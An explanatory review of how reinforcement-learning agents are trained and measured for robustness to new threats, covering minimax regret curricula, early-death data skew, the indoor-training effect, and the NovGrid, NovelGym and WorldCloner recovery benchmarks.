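Domain randomisation means training an agent on many randomly generated versions of a game. The designer writes a program, called a level generator, that draws new settings for each episode, and the policy learns to get the highest average return over all of them. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), this has worked well in several applications.

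Suppose the generator gives every enemy a random colour, a random amount of damage and a speed of up to two cells per step. The agent then can't rely on recognising one particular creature, and does better if it responds to how a creature moves and what happens on contact. A zombie that moves one cell per step would fall within the range of training even if that exact zombie never appeared, but a skeleton that shoots arrows would fall outside it if every enemy in training did harm only by touch.

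The evidence for this is indirect. Training with a few recoloured objects greatly reduced the losses in CrafterOOD, and Lim and Soh's robots almost stopped freezing after training beside a human who covered more ground. Neither study trained agents on a wide range of enemy types and then tested them on a new one.

Random levels can also include the important situations too rarely. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels contain zombies. In those levels the best policy scores 0.8, and a policy that ignores zombies scores 0.2. Ignoring zombies then lowers the average return over all levels by only 0.006. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could easily produce a policy that ignores zombies.

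### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to make rare levels count for more. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. In the example, ignoring zombies has a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on a zombie level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy

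min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a distribution over levels. An adversary chooses the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on them. As long as the policy ignores zombies, the adversary can choose nothing but zombie levels, so the 0.6 no longer disappears into an average.

The adversary could instead choose the levels with the lowest return, but it might then choose levels where no policy can succeed. If twenty zombies surround an unarmed agent at the start, every policy scores 0 and the agent learns nothing useful. Regret is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not choose that level.

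The researchers proved that a policy within a small margin of the best minimax regret stays within that margin of the best possible return under any mixture of levels the generator can produce. Ordinary training on average return has no such guarantee. If the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one is no larger than the margin of error in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal. The proof shows only that this is possible.

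They then trained agents in three small maze games with a mouse. In one, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" worked almost as well as "go to the cheese". Ordinary randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with only 1%. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough for ordinary randomisation.

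Exact regret depends on the best possible return on each level, which is rarely known, but the researchers could calculate it in their small mazes. With exact regret, the most flexible adversary, which also edits levels to make new ones, remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The results were less consistent with estimated regret, which treated the highest return an agent had ever achieved on a level as the best possible return. In the third game, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the levels that exposed the wrong goal had many keys and few chests. Agents seldom scored well on these levels by chance, so the estimate understated the levels' importance. The editing adversary that used this estimate did worse than plain randomisation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also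 concludes that current estimates are not good enough to find the hardest levels.

A deadly new enemy would probably cause the same error. If every agent so far has died immediately on the zombie levels, the highest return on record is close to the current agent's return. The estimated regret is then close to zero, even if a better policy could easily survive.

The method in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* has a similar weakness. It picks levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent wins half the time and is 0 when it always loses. This saves time on impossible levels, but it also gives no weight to an enemy the agent hasn't yet beaten. A designer could start with a slow or weak zombie that the agent sometimes beats, then make it harder.

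### The enemy that the generator cannot make

These methods can train an agent only on enemies that the level generator can produce. The guarantee for minimax regret covers "any distribution shift" only within the set of levels that the adversary can use. If the generator has no code for zombies, the adversary can't choose a zombie level, however high the policy's regret would be there.

An enemy missing from the starting levels can still be within this range. In the maze experiments, the level-editing method could keep the agent from learning the wrong goal even when none of the original levels exposed that goal, if its edits could create levels that did. Similarly, the original levels don't need to contain zombies if an editor can add them. The researchers assume that once designers have identified levels that expose a wrong goal, they can train on them, and that the reward on those levels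 is correct. Both assumptions fail for an enemy nobody has thought of.

The mazes contained no enemies, so these results show how to stop a policy from learning the wrong goal, not how to teach it to fight or escape. They are most relevant to an agent that can dodge but has never had a reason to.

### How deaths distort the training data

Even when the generator includes zombies, an agent may get little practice with them because they end its episodes early. If half of all training episodes contain zombies that kill the agent after 100 steps, and the other half last the full 10,000 steps, only about 1% of the agent's experience comes from worlds with zombies.

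Students described a version of this problem in a self-published project. They fine-tuned an agent to survive in Minecraft, a game in which hostile creatures come out at night. The agent usually died at night, but the game restarted by day after each death, so the agent got a lot of practice in daylight and little with the enemies that had killed it. The students therefore started 70% of episodes at night.

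Changing when episodes start could greatly increase the share of an agent's experience that comes at night. In the project's settings, day lasts 12,000 ticks (the game's unit of time) and night lasts 10,000. Suppose an agent always starts at dawn and dies after 1,000 ticks of night. About 8% of its experience is at night. If it instead starts 70% of its episodes at a random time of night and the rest at a random time of day, the night share rises to about 28%. The share isn't higher partly because an agent that occasionally starts just before dawn still gets a whole day.

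The students say their agent learned to avoid hostile creatures, but they didn't fully evaluate it and report no comparison with an agent trained without the extra night starts. They started from a model trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so the creatures were probably not new to it. The project is better evidence that the trap exists than that this remedy works.

In another of its experiments, the agent earned points only for collecting items. It kept dying of hunger or at night and never learned to protect itself, even though dying stopped it from collecting more. The students partly blame the model they started from, which had learned to gather resources but not to find food or build shelter. Training with enemies may therefore not teach an agent to survive them if it is rewarded for surviving only indirectly.

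### When training without the difficulty works better

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that agents sometimes do better in a difficult environment if they train in an easier one instead. They named the effect after tennis players who learn the basics indoors, without wind, and then play outdoors.

They built 60 variants of simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, 33 of them for Pac-Man. In Pac-Man, the agent eats pellets in a maze and dies if a ghost catches it. Some variants added noise to the transition probabilities, so a ghost could occasionally end up somewhere the normal rules wouldn't allow. Others changed the ghosts' behaviour. An ordinary ghost chose among its legal moves at random, a directional ghost tended to approach Pac-Man, and a teleporting ghost could jump to a new place.

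Each comparison was between two groups of agents tested in the changed game, one trained in that game and the other in the original. The agents in the main experiments stored a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. Bono and colleagues trained them for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents.

The agents from the original game often did better. In Pac-Man, they beat the agents trained with noise in several mazes, at both low and high noise levels. In a test with teleporting ghosts, agents trained with randomly moving ghosts also beat agents trained with teleporting ghosts. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per group even a small difference can be significant. It is hard to say how much the agents gained, because the study plots the rewards as curves without printing final scores.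 It also gives two sets of rewards for Pac-Man, with a penalty for being caught of 200 points in the main text and 500 in the appendix.

The effect depended on what the agents had explored. Agents trained in the original game did as well as or better than those trained in the changed game when both groups had tried nearly the same combinations of states and actions, but agents trained in the changed game tended to do better when each group had tried many combinations that the other hadn't. Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between this difference in exploration and the advantage of training in the original game. Given their definitions of the two quantities, the correlations should be negative, so there is probably a sign error.

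This condition probably isn't met when the enemy is wholly new. A ghost that moves at random can eventually reach most of the maze, so an agent trained with one can learn what to do with a ghost in nearly every position before it meets a ghost that teleports. An agent trained without ghosts has never tried any action with a ghost present. The effect is therefore a reason to start training with an easier version of an enemy, but not to leave the enemy out of training.

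The result may also come from short training. Noise makes it harder to learn which actions are good, and agents in the noisy game might catch up if they trained for more than 1,000 episodes. An appendix reports consistent results for deep Q-networks in Pac-Man, using 50 agents trained for 10,000 episodes each, but the main text lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

The result also complicates using a retrained agent as the reference. If the retrained agent scores lower than an agent that never trained in the changed game, the calculated lack of robustness is negative, and the retrained agent may need more training.

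### How to measure recovery

An agent that keeps learning after the zombie appears may eventually recover. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for measuring this recovery in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. The experimenter chooses an episode well after the agent has learned its task. From then on, the tool uses a different function to build the world at the start of each episode. The agent gets no notice, and its observations and actions keep the same format.

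NovGrid comes with 11 ready-made changes, including moving the goal, requiring a second key and making lava harmless, but none adds an enemy. Balloch and colleagues sort changes by how they affect the best solution. A barrier makes the best solution longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" changes it without altering its length. A new enemy would usually be a barrier, since the agent has to fight it or go around it.

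*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a similar tool for a larger crafting game. Its procedure trains an agent, introduces the change, gives the agent time to adapt and then evaluates it. NovGrid mostly compares the agent's performance with a random agent's, while NovelGym compares it with the agent's own success rate before the change.

| What the tester wants to know | NovGrid | NovelGym |
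|---|---|---|
| How well does the old policy do right after the change? | Resilience: its performance minus that of a random agent | Novelty impact: success rate before the change minus success rate right after |
| How much does one episode of experience help? | One-shot adaptive performance | No measure |
| How long does recovery take? | Adaptive efficiency: steps until performance levels off | Time to adapt |
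| How good is the agent in the end? | Final performance above that of a random agent | Final success rate |
| Does the task now take longer? | No separate measure | Difference in average time to complete it |

In NovGrid's example, a PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps in a room where one of two keys opened the door, and then the other key became the right one. Before any further training, the agent's resilience was 0.05, barely above a random agent's score of 0. After one more episode of training, it was 0.22. The agent's reward took about 300,000 further steps to level off at about 0.8. Balloch and colleagues apparently ran only one agent, so the rise to 0.22 could be luck.

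NovelGym's task is to make a pogo stick, which takes 13 steps of gathering, trading and crafting. Goel and colleagues tested five changes with ten random seeds each. One change was helpful. The table shows the average number of steps two kinds of agent needed to adapt to the other four. The transfer agent is a PPO agent that continues training from its old weights. The hybrid agent follows a written plan and uses PPO only to find a way back to the plan when an action fails.

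| Change | Transfer agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 114,240 | 68,160 |
| The trader deals only from a distance | 350,880 | 96,480 |
| Fences surround the trees | 701,760 | 66,400 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 127,200 | 252,000 |

When a fire was added, the agents had to find a bucket of water to put it out before they could craft anything. Both the hybrid and transfer agents initially failed in every episode. The transfer agent needed about half as many steps to adapt as the hybrid agents, according to figures from Goel and colleagues, although they write that the hybrid agents adapted faster to every change.

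The fire is the closest of these changes to a threat, but it only blocks the crafting table. A zombie might hurt the hybrid agent without making any planned action fail. The agent starts learning only after an action fails, so it could continue its plan while losing health.

Goel and colleagues evidently calculated their measure of task time as the time after the change minus the time before, the reverse of their stated definition. Under that definition, a positive number would be an improvement, but their figures are positive for the harmful changes and negative for the helpful one, and they mark lower values as better.

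### How WorldCloner learns new rules

An agent might recover in fewer steps if it could practise in a model of its environment. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested a system called WorldCloner in NovGrid. WorldCloner combines a PPO policy with a world model made of written rules. Each rule specifies the states in which it applies, an action, and the effect of that action. For numerical features such as position, the rule stores only the lowest and highest values at which it applies. For features such as colour or object type, it stores a list of values.

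A simplified example with a corridor shows how the rules change. Suppose the cell at position 4 contains lava that is harmless at first.

1. The agent moves forward from position 1. No rule exists yet, so WorldCloner creates one: at position 1, moving forward adds 1 to the position.
2. The agent moves forward from positions 2, 3 and 4 with the same effect. WorldCloner widens the rule to cover positions 1 to 4.
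3. The agent makes the same moves again. The rule predicts them correctly, so nothing changes.
4. The lava becomes deadly. The agent moves forward from position 3 and dies, although the rule predicted that it would reach position 4. WorldCloner splits the rule into one for positions 1 to 2 and one for position 4, and adds a new rule that moving forward from position 3 is fatal.

One observation is enough to correct a rule, whereas a neural world model may need many. In an empty grid, the rules predicted almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps. However, widening a rule to fit a new observation can also extend it to untested cases. If the agent had moved forward only from positions 1 and 4, the widened rule would also cover positions 2 and 3, even though the agent had never moved forward from either.

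Once the agent has learned its original task, WorldCloner stops updating its rules and its policy. It resumes updating them when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same state. It then trains the policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined steps. A larger share of imagined steps kept the agent from fully recovering.

This detector might miss a zombie. No rule would list the zombie's object type, so there might be no matching rule to fail. WorldCloner could still create new rules for zombies once it was updating again, but another change might have to trigger the updates.

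### When harmless lava turns deadly

The next table gives the number of real steps each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs. The researchers counted an agent as recovered once it reached 95% of its final performance. PPO's policy learned only from real steps, while DreamerV2's learned only from imagined ones.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
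| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

The last change is the closest to a new threat. Before the change, the agent's best route led through the lava, so following that route afterward killed it. The two agents with a world model, WorldCloner and DreamerV2, needed about half as many real steps as PPO to recover. They were practically tied, so WorldCloner's written rules did not reduce encounters with the lava. The rules did save computation, since WorldCloner used only 1.8 million policy updates and DreamerV2 used 756 million.

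Three runs are too few for a precise comparison, and the results varied widely. In some runs, WorldCloner and DreamerV2 found the safe route early but couldn't follow it consistently. PPO's recovery is also in some doubt. Balloch (2024) repeats these results in the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* and says that PPO failed to reach the maximum performance, but the dissertation's table lists final scores of 0.971 for PPO, 0.972 for WorldCloner and 0.968 for DreamerV2.

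DreamerV2 had a different problem with the newly harmless lava. Its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so the policy avoided it and the model never got evidence that it was safe. Balloch also tested eleven exploration methods, and some never discovered that the lava had become safe. An agent is more likely to notice a new enemy that chases it, but an agent that learned to flee from zombies could have the same problem if the zombies later became harmless.

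Recovering from a zombie's arrival would probably be harder than recovering from the lava's. To avoid the lava, the agent only had to learn another route, and WorldCloner received object types and positions as ready-made features. Balloch notes that the system has worked only in discrete worlds without chance, and that its rule learning has no performance guarantees. A zombie that moves partly at random would require rules with several possible effects. WorldCloner's design allows such rules, but the experiments didn't test them.

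### What is recovery worth if the first encounter kills?

The number of steps an agent needs to recover doesn't show how often it dies along the way. In the dissertation, the reward for reaching the goal in an 8-by-8 grid is 1 − t/640, where t is the number of steps taken and 640 is the limit. The scores before and after the change, 0.992 and 0.972, correspond to routes of about 5 and 18 steps. WorldCloner's 1.07 million steps would fill about 1,700 episodes if each lasted the full 640 steps, but the real number must be higher because an episode ends early when the agent reaches the goal or dies. The researchers don't report how many of those episodes ended in the lava.

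The value of such a recovery depends on how many episodes follow. In the invented zombie test, the frozen policy lost 6 points per episode because it was not robust. Suppose an agent that keeps learning reduces this loss steadily to zero over 2,000 episodes, losing 6,000 points in total. Over 100,000 episodes, that averages only 0.06 points per episode, so learning removes almost all of the loss. An agent that plays only ten episodes still loses nearly 6 points in each, about as much as the frozen policy.

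If the agent has only one life, what it learns from a fatal encounter can help only other copies of the agent. A developer could run 100 copies in separate games and train one policy on all their experience, which would shorten the recovery but not prevent the early deaths. After the first reports of zombies, the developer could also add them to the level generator, so that later versions train against them before release.

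WorldCloner can write a rule about deadly lava after one observation, but its policy needs about a million more steps to change its behavior. A simple safeguard might help sooner than a policy update by checking each action against the rules and blocking any predicted to be fatal. This might keep the agent out of the lava cell that killed it from its second life on, although Balloch and colleagues didn't test it. Against a zombie, the rules would also have to predict where the zombie will move.

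Current measures of recovery would mostly miss the benefit of such a safeguard. One-shot adaptive performance comes closest, but it is scored after a whole episode of experience, so if the first encounter kills the agent, it measures performance only after that death. Testers could also report the share of agents that survive their first encounter and the number of deaths before performance recovers. The death count would distinguish an agent that recovers in a million steps after three deaths from one that takes just as long but dies thousands of times.
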